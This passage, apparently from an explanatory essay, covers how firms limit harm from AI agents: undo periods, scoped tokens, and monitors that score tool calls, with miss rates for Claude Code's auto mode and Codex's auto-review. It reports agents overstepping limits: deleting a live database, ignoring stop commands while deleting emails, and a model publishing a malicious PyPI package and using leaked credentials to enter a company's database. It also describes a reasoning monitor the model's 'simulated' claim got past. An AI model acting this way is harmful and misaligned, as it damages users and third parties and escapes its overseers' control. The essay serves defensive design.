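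Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo that kind of deletion, but the same command sent through the API deleted the data immediately. The token also gave access to everything in the account, although Railway offered narrower ones. A token limited to a single test project would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour undo on the API would have made it easy to reverse. Limiting the number of deletions would have been useless, since the agent needed only one. Railway recovered the data and, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), extended the 48-hour undo to the API.

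The undo period has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the deletion. The loss of PocketOS's live database was obvious, but a firm might not open last year's contracts for months. If an agent deletes them at 6 pm on a Friday, a 48-hour undo period ends before anyone returns to the office. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted items for 30 days, including those deleted by API or command line. Users can empty the trash immediately, so a firm should block its agents from doing so.

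Stopping an agent partway through a deletion can be difficult too. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had tried to delete her emails although she had told it to ask first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the agent lost this instruction when its software shortened the conversation to save space. The agent also ignored repeated commands to stop, and she had to shut it down on the computer running it. Software that required her approval for each deletion would have worked even after the agent lost the instruction.

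### Scoring tool calls

A tool call is an agent's request to run a command, send a message or use another program. Some coding agents now check these calls much as banks score payments. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing the current project need no check. Other calls go to a second model for a quick yes-or-no decision, and any call it flags gets a slower review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. Text planted in a document therefore can't influence the second model directly.

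On 10,000 real tool calls, the quick check flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the slower review reduced this to 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. If one call in 1,000 were harmful, about one alarm in six would be correct. That is acceptable because false alarms do little harm. The agent usually finds a safer way to do the job, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

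In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, if a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the model might treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history. A signed mandate avoids some of this guesswork.

In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers were shown one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful than they would on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the gap is large enough that some of it is probably real. Refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests, a clear sign of approval fatigue.

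OpenAI's Codex relies more on limiting what the agent can reach. In a sample of 10,000 actions described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. A second model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. In tests on artificial cases, it caught about 90% of the actions that went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

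If a bank's scoring misses a bad payment, a spending cap still limits the loss. An undetected data leak has no similar limit unless the firm has also restricted the data the agent can reach. A 90% detection rate is therefore less reassuring for an agent that can read the whole customer file than for one that can look up only 50 orders a day.

### A malicious package on a public site

A spending cap does little to prevent harm when the harmful action costs nothing, as another of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests shows. The model Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions, which told staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site where most users of the programming language Python get their software. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but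 the site was real.

The model needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number. It then found a free email service that didn't require one, and published three versions of the package. They were online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's leaked credentials to get into its database.

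The model had no money to spend, so a spending cap of zero wouldn't have changed anything. A limit of one release a day would have blocked two of the three versions, but one may have been enough to cause harm. Blocking the connection to PyPI would have prevented the incident. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

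PyPI could also have limited the harm with a version of the new-payee hold, delaying the first release from a new account for a few hours. Its own security systems removed the package after about an hour, but that didn't help the 15 systems that had already installed it. If they had checked the package during a hold, they would probably have caught it before anyone installed it. But honest programmers publishing their first package would have to wait too.

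Scoring gave mixed results when Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The auto mode check would have blocked two of them. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI attack because it relied on the model's written claim that everything was simulated. That claim made the package no less harmful to the 15 systems, so a monitor should score an upload mainly on its contents and destination.
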